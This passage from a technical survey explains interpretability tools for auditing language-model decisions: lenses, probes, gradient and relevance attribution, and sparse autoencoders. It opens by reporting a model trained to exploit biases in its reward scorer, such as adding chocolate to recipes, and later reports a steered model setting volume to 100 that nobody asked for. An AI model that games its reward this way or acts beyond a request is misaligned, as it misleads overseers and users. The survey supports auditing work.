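They also examined a test model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scores its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. At the start of the model's replies, the Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias", even for questions like "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without this training, and the logit lens showed neither in the trained model. From these two words, an auditor could tell that something was wrong and roughly what kind of thing, but not that one of the biases concerns chocolate.

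### Subtracting one prompt from another

Tuomi's contrastive projection deals with the common words that fill the middle layers. It takes two closely matched prompts, subtracts one activation from the other at the same layer and position, and reads the difference through U:

scores = (x₁ − x₂) · U

Subtraction cancels anything the two prompts share. For "The hot dog was" minus "The cold dog was", Phi-2's list contained "fried", "crispy" and "delicious" from layer 8. The reverse subtraction gave "grooming" and "breeds".

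The result depends heavily on how well the prompts match. Tuomi compared a text about reading a novel with one about watching a lecture. When both texts ended in "dull", the lists contained "novels" and "literary" for the first and "lectures" and "students" for the second. When one text ended in "dull" and the other in "boring", word endings such as "ly" and "ers" dominated the lists until the last few layers.

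The result also depends on which token's activations are compared. At "Japan" in "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan", the model predicts "is" next in both cases, and the difference between the activations decodes to words about places and money. At the next token, "is", the model's predictions differ, and the difference between the activations decodes to "Tokyo" on one side and "yen" on the other.

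For the car, an auditor could subtract the activations for the prompt with a new BMW from those for the prompt with a used BMW. At the final colon, the model is about to answer "yes" to one prompt and "no" to the other, so the difference would probably mostly reflect those answers, which the auditor could learn by sampling. At an earlier position, the difference might show what the model has stored about the car's condition, but the activations for a white car and a black car would also differ there, even though color doesn't affect this decision. The auditor also has to choose what to vary, so the method can't reveal a factor that nobody has thought of.

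The particular words deserve little weight. Tuomi ran the same contrast on five networks that differed only in their random starting values. All five distinguished the two prompts, but the overlap between their top-ten lists was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tuomi also chose the published examples as the most illustrative of several hundred readings, so they don't show how often a reading makes sense.

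### Factors that never reach the top of the list

Many concepts have no single token. The Jacobian lens shows "blackmail" only as "black", for example, and a reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues built an extension that covers about 12,700 common words, including long ones, by averaging the model's activations just before each word is due to appear. When they swapped Tchaikovsky for Beethoven in the activations and asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model said "German" instead of "Russian". Swapping only the first fragments of the two names did not change the answer this way. But the extension sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and someone must choose its vocabulary in advance, so it would still miss a factor such as "a debt-to-income ratio above 40%".

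A list of words also doesn't show how the words relate. If "used" and "price" both appeared for the BMW, the auditor could not tell whether the decision requires both a used car and a low price or whether either is enough. Words can also rank highly for reasons unrelated to the decision. "Price", for example, is likely to appear in almost any text about buying a car.

Weak signals may not appear at all. Suppose a share f of an activation's squared length lies along one token's direction, while the rest points in a random direction. With a large vocabulary, some unrelated tokens will score highly by chance, and the right one stands out only if f is above a threshold that Tuomi gives as

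f* = 2 ln(2V) / (d + 2 ln(2V))

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and d is the number of values in the activation. For the small Gemma 2 model this comes to about 1.1%. Real activations are harder to read than this, because the rest isn't random and tends to favour common words. Averaging over N matched pairs of prompts reduces the random part by a factor of √N, which lets weaker signals through, but again only for a contrast that the auditor already has in mind.

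An activation can contain a factor that is missing from the top of the list, even when the factor has a common one-word name. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, used the Jacobian lens to guess which way each of two models would move in a grid maze. For one model, the lens did barely better than chance at a layer where trained probes were usually right.

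## Probes trained on activations

A probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples, so it can detect information that has no one-word name or never reaches the top of a lens's list. But someone has to choose the property it predicts and supply the labels.

### Fitting and testing a probe

Suppose an auditor wants to read the car's condition from the small Gemma 2 model. They run the model on a thousand car prompts and save the activation h at the same layer and token position each time, for example layer 12 at the final colon. They label each activation 1 if the car is used and 0 if it is new. Then they fit a vector w, which has one weight for each of the 2,304 numbers in h, and a single number b:

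score = w · h + b

A positive score predicts "used" and a negative one "new". The usual way to fit w and b is logistic regression. It turns the score into a probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) and minimises

loss = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is the label. A simpler recipe takes w to be the average activation for used cars minus the average activation for new ones. Researchers often prefer it when they also want to steer the model, which means adding a multiple of w to its activations and watching what changes.

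The last step is to test the probe on prompts that were not used to fit it. A linear probe with 2,304 weights can almost always fit a thousand activations perfectly, even if the labels are random, so its accuracy on the training prompts is uninformative. Researchers usually fit a probe at each of the model's 26 layers and keep the one that scores best. Because the best score is partly luck, they need one set of held-out prompts to choose the probe and another to measure its accuracy.

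### When the probe learns the task itself

Even a probe that scores well on unseen cases may be computing the decision itself rather than reading it from the activations. The model's decision about a car depends only on the ten fields. If an activation contains all ten values, a powerful probe trained on the model's decisions could learn the purchase rule and apply it, even at a layer where the model has not yet computed its decision. If the rule uses only one field, a linear probe could do the same.

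Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo's activations cannot contain these invented labels, so a probe can only succeed by recognising words and memorising a label for each. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

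selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes, because the same network learned made-up labels almost as well. The linear probe is nearly as accurate and much more selective, meaning that it does much worse on made-up labels than on real ones. This is one reason most recent studies use linear probes.

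A control has to account for the shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation from a chain of reasoning into another run would recover the answer. Activations from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising an activation's position in the chain. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

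The most relevant control for comparing probes with black-box methods is a classifier given only the text. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026), a linear probe predicted which of an agent's tool calls depended on which earlier ones, with an AUROC of about 0.87. A classifier that used only the order of the calls scored 0.79, and one that also used tool names and overlapping wording scored 0.83. The activations added some information, but the transcript alone was enough to get most of the probe's improvement over chance.

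### Ten accurate probes and no rule

Zhong and colleagues state all ten fields in every prompt, so an auditor could train one probe per field and find that each is accurate at some layer and position. The auditor would have recovered the prompt's contents but still wouldn't know that the answer depends on the condition and not on the color.

A model's activations can encode a property that its training task doesn't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained older kinds of network to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still read tense from these networks with 78–83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They did about as well on networks trained on the same amount of unrestricted text. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained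 word vectors that the networks started with. Without those vectors, accuracy was only 60–63%. The car models also started from a pretrained model, which could probably represent colors before it was trained on any purchase decisions.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that removing some information that was easy to read from the activations had almost no effect on the models' behaviour, as with phrase boundaries in BERT.

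The auditor might instead compare the ten probes at the final colon, expecting the deciding field to be clearest there. This would probably work for a one-field rule, because the activation at the colon has to contain the answer, and "used" coincides with "yes" on every car. But the auditor could see the same match in the model's answers, without reading any activations. Running the model on a thousand prompts to train the probes also produces a thousand answers, and about ten are usually enough to identify a one-field rule.

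Probes also test only factors that someone has already named and can label. The fields of a car come with labels, but an auditor who suspected that formality mattered in loan decisions would have to rate the formality of hundreds of applications to train a probe. The probe would then show whether the model represents formality. The auditor could instead rewrite the applications to be more or less formal and see whether the decisions change, which tests the factor directly.

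### Reading the decision before the written reasoning

Probes have worked better for reading the decision itself than for reading the factors behind it. Probes for the decision use the model's own answers as training labels, so nobody has to name a factor or rate any cases.

In addition to replacing models' written reasoning with an ellipsis, Cox and colleagues trained probes on the same five models and four tasks. They took activations at the colon of "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning begins, and built each probe from the difference between the average activations for cases that ended in yes and cases that ended in no. Each task had 500 cases for fitting and 500 for testing. The prompts listed yes and no as options A and B in random order, so a probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

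| Task | AUROC across the five models | Average change in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is an action socially acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Does a sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | +1.2 points |
| Is a sentence about sports plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | +9.4 points |
| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688–0.878 | +9.7 points |

These scores come from the best layer for each model and task. Cox and colleagues chose that layer using the test cases, so the scores are slightly inflated. The probes did worst on the logic task, where the models seem to work out much of the answer as they write.

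The ellipsis left most answers unchanged, so an auditor could usually predict the final answer by making the model skip its reasoning, and a probe added little. The main exception is Gemma 2 9B on the sports task, where about half of the answers changed but the probe still reached 0.956. Here the activation seems to have predicted the final answer better than the model's immediate answer did. But the ellipsis may have confused the model, because it got 78% of these questions right when the prompt asked for an immediate answer in the ordinary way.

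To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added multiples of it to the activations at every token the model generated. As a baseline, they added random directions of the same length, at right angles to the probe's. The probe's direction changed more answers than the random ones in every combination, and the gap was widest in the two largest models. Sometimes the model generated a false premise that fit its new answer, for example that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

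This shows that the direction affects the answer, but not that the model had settled on its answer in advance. The researchers also steered the tokens where the model states its answer, so part of the effect may come from changing that last word directly. Steering often damaged the reasoning too. In a sample of 200 responses that had changed to a wrong answer, a judge model found that 108 contained both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them.

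The results were also weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering. Probes trained on its activations scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering worked no better than steering along the random directions.

Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success with reasoning models and tool calls. They fitted logistic probes at roughly every fourth layer and at nine positions, from just before the reasoning to the first token after it. The middle and late layers worked best. Before the model had written anything, AUROC at the best layer was above 0.95 for three of the four combinations of model and benchmark. It fell noticeably 5–10% of the way through the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's predictions at the start and end matched more than 80% of the time.

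They then steered 100 cases in each direction. With the strongest push, the share of decisions that changed was:

| Model | Benchmark | From tool call to no call | From no call to tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

With Qwen3-4B's reasoning switched off, the same steering changed only 18–29% of decisions. Steering seems to work partly through the reasoning, where the model often justifies the new choice.

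A user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The probe gave a 16% chance of a tool call, and the model correctly declined. After steering, the model reasoned that the user must have meant the volume tool, and set the volume to 100. From the probe's output, the researchers could predict that the model would probably decline, but couldn't tell that the missing playback tool was the reason. The probes that Cox and colleagues trained also predict decisions without identifying the factors behind them. Some of the Qwen3-4B probe's accuracy may also come from the prompt, since some prompts in When2Call list no tools, which is enough to guess the decision.

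### Which of two documents the model follows

In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) found a direction that does correspond to a factor. They gave Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, questions together with two documents that supported different answers. In one example, the first document dated Ireland's independence to 1922 and the second to 1985. The model answered 1985 without mentioning the conflict. The second document is a decision factor here because changing its date would presumably change the answer, while changing the date in the first would not.

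Assefa and Cho took the average activation for answers from the second document and subtracted the average for answers from the first. This direction identified the source document in new cases with an AUROC of 0.994 at layer 13 of 24, using activations averaged over the answer's tokens. It worked equally well when they swapped the order of the documents. In Gemma 3 1B, the best layer was 12 of 26, with an AUROC of 0.98.

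Steering changed which document Qwen followed. Without steering, 51.5% of answers came from the second document. Pushing the activations one way raised this to 74.7%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 32.2%. Pushing them in a random direction left it between 51% and 52.3%. The effect was much weaker in Gemma, where steering changed the source in 28 of 960 cases, compared with 2 for a random direction.

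However, the direction is most accurate while the model is writing its answer. Probes at the end of the prompt and at the first token of the response did much worse for Qwen. Once the model has written "1985", a reader can tell which document it followed, because only one of them gives that date. Assefa and Cho labelled their training cases the same way, by matching answers to documents. The probe therefore finds a real factor, but sampling also reveals it, and the probe doesn't explain why the model preferred that document.

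Whether the model will mention the conflict is a separate decision, which a probe can predict before the response begins, though less accurately. For Qwen, the probe had an AUROC of 0.77 at layer 17 on the last token before the response. This prediction could be useful because the model mentioned the conflict in only 35.3% of 1,500 responses, even when the prompt asked it to.

### Probes compared with repeated sampling

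Sampling takes a lot of compute when a model reasons at length, because a different word early on can lead to a different answer. To measure this, researchers can stop a response at each token, generate many alternative continuations, and count the final answers. This shows how likely each answer is at that point, but can take millions of tokens for a single response.

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether a linear probe could predict these probabilities from one activation of Llama-3.2 3B, using ten multiple-choice maths problems. They scored the probe by KL divergence, where lower is better. To show how much a probe can predict from the words alone, they trained a second probe on the activations of a different model, Gemma-2 2B, as it read the same text.

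At layer 8, the probe scored 0.11 on Llama's own activations and 0.19 on Gemma's, where lower is better. Always predicting the most common answer scored 0.85. Llama's activations therefore contained something that the text did not, but the Gemma probe achieved about nine tenths of the Llama probe's improvement over the 0.85 baseline. Both probes did best around layers 6 to 10. In later layers, the score stayed low for Llama and got worse for Gemma.

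The study by Zur and colleagues is too small to show that probes can replace resampling. They tested the probes on held-out tokens, not held-out problems, and neighbouring tokens in a response often have nearly the same answer probabilities. They also had to resample to get the training labels, so the probe would save work only if it carried over to new problems.

Stronger evidence that activations can contain something sampling misses comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They asked three open models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then measured how well different scores ranked the candidate answers:

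K = pairs with the correct answer ranked above the incorrect one / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

One score came from a linear probe on the model's activations. The others used only its output probabilities: how likely it was to write the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and how likely it was to call the answer correct when asked. Asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. Two candidate answers were correct and four were incorrect, which made eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in all eight pairs, and the best of the other scores did so in five.

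On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than that of the best output-based score (57% higher for Gemma and 14% for Llama). In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the correct answer never appeared in the 1,000 samples. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required that the model had sampled no other wording of the correct answer and gave that answer a probability below 1%.

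Some of this advantage may come from training, since Gekhman and colleagues fitted the probe on 2,000 questions with labelled answers, while the output-based scores were not fitted to labelled data. The correct answers in that set always matched the dataset's wording, and the incorrect ones came from unusually random sampling, so the probe may have partly learned to recognise the dataset's style. The practical gain was also modest. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable one. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, the probe would have reached 32.0%.

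The advantage probes have on yes-or-no questions doesn't carry over to finding the factors behind a decision. Such a question has only two possible answers, so the correct one is always among the candidates, whereas a list of candidate factors may omit the one that mattered. And if a model's activations favour the right answer but its output never does, that information is present but doesn't determine the output.

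## Gradient attribution and relevance patching

Gradient attribution measures how much the logit difference Δ would change if part of the input changed slightly. If the model stores a fact but doesn't use it, changing that fact doesn't affect Δ, so the fact scores zero even if a probe can easily read it. This is the main reason gradient methods can find decision factors while lenses and probes mostly recover the contents of the prompt.

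### Stored facts and used facts

Suppose an activation holds three numbers, each 1 or 0, for whether a car is used (u), whether it is a BMW (b) and whether it is black (k). The later layers compute

Δ = 4u + 0b + 0k − 2

For the used white BMW, the numbers are 1, 1 and 0, so Δ is 2 and the answer is yes. For a new one, Δ is −2 and the answer is no. Three probes would read all three facts perfectly, and the logit lens would show only that the model favours "yes". The gradient of Δ, which lists how fast Δ changes with each number, is (4, 0, 0), where the only non-zero entry is for the condition.

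In a real model, nobody knows in advance which numbers hold which facts. Researchers can take gradients with respect to learned features inside the network, such as SAE features, but the simplest choice is the input tokens. Write e_t for the embedding of token t. A backward pass works from Δ down through the layers with the chain rule and gives the gradients for all tokens at once. Zhong and colleagues score each token by the length of its gradient, then add up the scores of the tokens in each field:

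s_t = ‖∂Δ/∂e_t‖

S(field) = sum of s_t over the field's tokens

The length is the fastest rate at which Δ could change if the embedding moved in any direction. That direction may not lead to another word, so a high score for "used" doesn't guarantee that some replacement would change the answer. The score also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether "used" favours yes or no. For a particular replacement, the gradient gives an estimate:

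Δ(new) − Δ(used) ≈ (e_new − e_used) · ∂Δ/∂e_used

When a prompt has only ten fields, an auditor can easily measure such changes exactly by editing it. Gradients save more work on long documents, where one backward pass covers thousands of tokens and the auditor doesn't have to think of replacement text. But gradients only identify places in the text. If a loan decision depended on how formal the text was, the scores would be spread over many words, and a reader would have to guess what those words had in common.

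### Where plain gradients mislead

A gradient describes tiny changes, while a decision factor is defined by whole ones, such as a different price. Suppose a model recommends any car that costs less than about $40,000. With p for the price in thousands of dollars, two simple units are enough to build this rule:

Δ = 8 × [max(0, 41 − p) − max(0, 39 − p)] − 8

Below $39,000 the bracket equals 2 and Δ is 8. Above $41,000 the bracket is 0 and Δ is −8. The BMW costs $37,259, so the two units give 3.741 and 1.741. A slightly higher price would lower both by the same amount, so the gradient is exactly zero, even though only the price affects Δ. The gradient is non-zero only between $39,000 and $41,000, where about 2% of the benchmark's random prices fall. An auditor with ten random cars would have a 19% chance of seeing at least one in that range.

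A common remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a path from one input to another and multiplies the average by the distance between them. If the price rises from $37,259 to $60,000 in ten equal steps, one step lands inside the narrow range, and the estimated change in Δ is −18.2, close to the true change of −16. This takes ten backward passes instead of one, and someone has to choose the second input.

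Trained networks seem to be less abrupt than this example. In the car models, the average gradient score for price was 211 when the rule used the price and 46 when it didn't. For every field, a randomly chosen score from a model that used the field was higher than one from a model that didn't at least 79% of the time, so the difference was not limited to a few cars near the cutoff.

The gradient for one field also depends on the other fields. If a car qualifies only when it is used (u), white (w) and all-wheel drive (a), the model might compute Δ = 8 × u × w × a − 4. The slope for u is 8 × w × a, which is 8 for the BMW and zero for any car that fails either of the other two conditions. Changing one field at a time would also show no effect of u for those cars.

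Gradient estimates also go wrong because the model rescales the activation to a standard size before each attention step and each MLP. Suppose an activation has just two numbers, 10 and 1. Dividing both by the activation's length, about 10.05, turns the first into 0.995. Raising the first number from 10 to 11 also makes the activation longer, so the result rises only to 0.996. Because this slope is so small, the gradient gives a predicted drop of about 0.01 in the output if the first number is removed, while the actual drop is 0.995.

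Attention causes a similar problem, because the weights that determine how much a position reads from each earlier one must sum to 1. When one weight is already close to 1, a small change in the input barely affects it, but a large change could shift attention entirely to other positions.

### Swapping activations and running the model again

Activation patching measures the effect of a whole change directly. It uses two prompts, for example one with a used BMW and one with a new BMW. The researcher saves the activations from the second prompt, then reruns the first with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart:

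effect = Δ(first prompt with the swapped activation) − Δ(first prompt)

If the swap turns the yes into a no, the difference between "used" and "new" affects the decision through that activation. The answers to the two prompts already show whether the condition is a factor, and patching shows where in the network it acts.

It is also slow. The 60-token prompt on the small Gemma 2 model has 1,560 activations, so testing each one takes 1,560 reruns for a single pair of prompts. Attribution patching replaces these with an estimate:

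estimate = (a_new − a_used) · ∂Δ/∂a

Here a_new and a_used are the values of the same activation under the two prompts. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all 1,560.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured this shortcut's average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. The error ranged from 7% to 69% across fourteen combinations of model and task. For the small Gemma 2 model, it was 17% on a task about names and 52% on recalling facts.

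Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responds to the swap. The curvature of the patched component itself was almost uncorrelated with the curvature that mattered, so corrections based on it failed. Zhang and Wang instead add a second-order term for the whole network:

corrected estimate = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient, δ is the change in the activation, and H is the table of second derivatives of the model's score. The correction lowered Gemma's two errors to 9% and 43%, and applying it in five smaller steps lowered them to 7% and 41%, so fact recall remained hard to estimate. In the price example, a single correction would not change the estimate, because the second derivative at $37,259 is also zero.

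### Changing the backward pass

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, took a different approach. Relevance patching (RelP) leaves the forward pass alone and changes the rules of the backward pass. The rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that starts with the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, trying to keep the total constant. RelP puts the resulting coefficient, ρ, where attribution patching has the gradient:

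RelP estimate = (a_new − a_used) · ρ

| Part of the network | Rule in the backward pass | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Treat the size that the activation is divided by as a constant | Stops large activations from losing nearly all their credit |
| Nonlinearity, x × g(x) | Treat g(x) as a constant | Ignores the slope of g itself |
| Product of two computed values | Halve the gradient | Stops the same output from being counted twice |
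| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constants | Gives credit only to the content that attention carries |
| Linear step | Use the ordinary gradient | Already exact for a linear step |

In the earlier example, the normalisation rule makes the estimate exact. It fixes the length at 10.05, so the slope is 1/10.05 and the estimated effect of removing the 10 is 0.995.

The rule for products applies to modern MLPs, which multiply pairs of numbers computed from the same activation. If the numbers are 3 and 4, the output is 12. Multiplying each number by its gradient gives 12 for both, or 24 in total. The rule halves each result to 6, so the two add up to the output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this rule keeps the total constant through such an MLP.

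But the shares can be wrong even when their total is constant. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network computes (2 × 3) × 4, equal splitting gives the three inputs 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. In either case, setting any one input to zero would remove the whole 24. A rule with three conditions that must all hold is a product of this kind, so unequal relevance scores don't show that one condition matters more than another.

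The attention rule gives no credit to a word that matters only because it directs attention elsewhere. Even so, You and colleagues found that fixing the attention weights produced scores that better matched the effect of removing words from BERT's input, mainly in the middle and late layers. In earlier layers, passing some credit through the weights could work better. Jafari and colleagues list the attention rule but did not use it in their own experiments.

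None of these rules fixes the price example. Both units are switched on at $37,259, so treating their switches as constants leaves two equal and opposite slopes, which still cancel.

### How closely RelP matches activation patching

Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. Mary gave a book to", which the model should complete with "John". They made 100 pairs of prompts by swapping the two people's roles, then correlated the estimates from attribution patching and RelP with the results of activation patching. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. Each cell below lists the correlation for attribution patching first, then the one for RelP.

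| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.753 → 0.968 | 0.979 → 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.740 → 0.853 | 0.461 → 0.965 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.391 → 0.769 | 0.942 → 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.230 → 0.549 | 0.395 → 0.569 |

Across all eight models, RelP was closer in 23 of 24 comparisons, using the same two forward passes and one backward pass. The best-known result is the increase from 0.006 to 0.956 for GPT-2 Large, but the row for Gemma 2 2B matters more here because the car example uses that model. Its MLP estimates were already good, and the main gain was in the residual stream. RelP did worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so these results are weak evidence about how well it works on much larger models. They also come from a single, highly regular task.

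On a broader benchmark, RelP no longer had an advantage over plain gradients. Arora and colleagues used RelP to find the parts of a Llama 3.1 model responsible for each of five tasks. The score measures how far the selected parts depart from the full model's behaviour, so lower is better, and random selection scores 0.74. RelP and the best method based on plain gradients both averaged 0.08. That benchmark tests large components, such as whole attention heads. In a test of subject-verb agreement using individual neurons, RelP did better than Integrated Gradients and used one backward pass instead of ten.

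### RelP on the car example

Zhong and colleagues apply RelP's backward pass to the input tokens and add up the lengths of the token scores in each field, as with plain gradients. For the used BMW, condition correctly ranks first, but its score of 7.85 is not far above the 6.82 for price. An auditor who saw only this car might reasonably suspect both.

The scores look more convincing when compared with typical values for the same field. The last two columns below are averages over 80 car models with rules of one to four fields.

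| Field | Score for the BMW | Average when the rule ignores the field | Average when the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 7.85 | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| Price | 6.82 | 7.3 | 15.7 |
| Year | 4.80 | 7.1 | 11.4 |
| Horsepower | 3.74 | 6.9 | 15.7 |
| Interior | 3.08 | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Fuel economy | 2.09 | 3.4 | 18.1 |
| Seats | 1.99 | 2.7 | 7.7 |
| Drivetrain | 1.78 | 3.9 | 14.0 |
| Brand | 1.62 | 3.0 | 10.2 |
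| Color | 0.91 | 1.8 | 10.0 |

The condition's score is about three times its average in models that ignore it. Price, year and horsepower each score below their average in models that ignore them, so their high ranks are weak evidence about this model's rule.

The number of tokens is probably part of the reason. Gemma splits numbers into separate digits, and the field score is a sum over tokens. The five numeric fields rank in order of the BMW's digit counts, which are five for price, four for year, three for horsepower, two for fuel economy and one for seat count.

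The auditor in the benchmark receives the scores for each of ten cars and their average. Averaging reduces the effect of unusual details in any one car, such as a price far from the cutoff, but a field with more tokens keeps its advantage. The auditor could correct for this by comparing each field's score with its usual score in other models, if they are available.

Zhong and colleagues also measured what explains the variation in the scores, using the five fields with two possible values, such as condition and color. The field's identity explained only 3% of the variation in RelP's scores. Whether the rule used the field explained a further 56%, compared with 19% for plain gradients. RelP's scores therefore mostly reflect the decision, but they raise the auditor's held-out accuracy by only a few percentage points over sampling alone.

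### Objections to attribution scores

Researchers criticised gradient attribution long before they applied it to language models. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021), Shah, Jain and Netrapalli found that its basic assumption, that large gradients mark the features that matter, can fail badly in ordinary image classifiers. The assumption held up reasonably well in classifiers trained to resist adversarial inputs (images altered slightly to cause mistakes). How much a gradient reveals therefore depends on how the model was trained. The car models may be unusually easy cases for gradient attribution because they were trained for a long time on clean rules.

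Even when the rule is known, attribution scores can give much of the credit to the wrong features. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, trained small networks on tables with 20 features, only five or six of which mattered. The usual score, each feature's value times its gradient, gave irrelevant features 30% of the credit when the rule was linear and 54% when features interacted. Spreading the credit evenly would have given them 70–75%, so the scores were informative but noisy.

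Katakam then kept only the directions in which gradients were consistently large across the training data. This cut the misplaced credit to 7% for the linear rule but only to 40% for the interacting one. Pooling many cases helps, as it does for the cars, but it doesn't solve the problem of interacting factors.

Different attribution methods also often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also cite a proof that no method can have every property one would reasonably want. They respond that each method depends on its own choices, such as what to compare the input with when measuring importance, so researchers should state those choices along with the scores. For example, plain gradients compare the input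 with tiny variations of itself, while Integrated Gradients compares it with a chosen alternative.

Stating the choices makes a score easier to interpret, but doesn't show that the score is right. Decision factors can be tested directly, because their definition specifies what should happen when the feature changes. In the BMW example, an auditor unsure whether the decision depends on condition or price could change "used" to "new", then change it back and try several prices. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) applies the same principle inside the network, treating RelP's scores as hypotheses about which neurons matter and testing them by intervention.

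## Sparse autoencoder features

Attribution scores on input tokens show which words in a prompt are important, but not what they have in common. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits an activation into features from a large learned dictionary, each usually with a short label such as "car brands and models". Unlike training a probe, using an SAE doesn't require naming a factor in advance, and a label can describe a topic that no single word covers. But hundreds of features are active across the layers, and most of them describe the text rather than the reason for the decision.

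### Encoding and decoding an activation

An SAE is a small neural network with two steps. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild h. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, give the standard form:

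f = ReLU(W_enc (h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + b_dec

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, f_i is the strength of feature i, and d_i is its direction. Training sets the directions, the matrix W_enc and the two b vectors. The dictionary has many more features than the activation has numbers. The small Gemma 2 model has activations of 2,304 numbers, and a widely used public SAE for it has about 16,000 features per layer.

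Training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation, and the second penalises the use of many features. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could use 3 of the first and 4 of the second, or 5 of the third. Both options rebuild the activation exactly, but the strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours the single feature. Over many activations, common combinations tend to get their own directions.

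The standard SAE training loss doesn't measure whether a feature affects the model's decision. Researchers usually train SAEs on activations from general text, so a frequent pattern can get a feature even if no answer depends on it, and a factor that matters for only one task may not get one.

A low loss also doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from features they had chosen. Three of the four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

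Makelov and colleagues found two problems with SAEs in GPT-2 Small. When an activation contained two relevant attributes, the SAE often learned only the one with the slightly larger magnitude. It also tended to split a simple binary attribute into many features that were hard to interpret. In the car example, the condition could therefore be missing from the dictionary or split across a dozen features.

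### How features get their labels

A new feature is a numbered direction with no label. To label it, researchers collect passages where it is most active and ask a language model what the passages have in common. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, gave the labelling model ten such passages and ten where the feature was inactive. They scored each label by how well it separated further passages where the feature was active from ones where it was inactive.

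The features were relabelled because their public labels, which come from general text, fit hospital notes badly. One feature was labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in the notes it was active on heart valve replacements. Another, whose label was about highway development, was active on the word "bypass".

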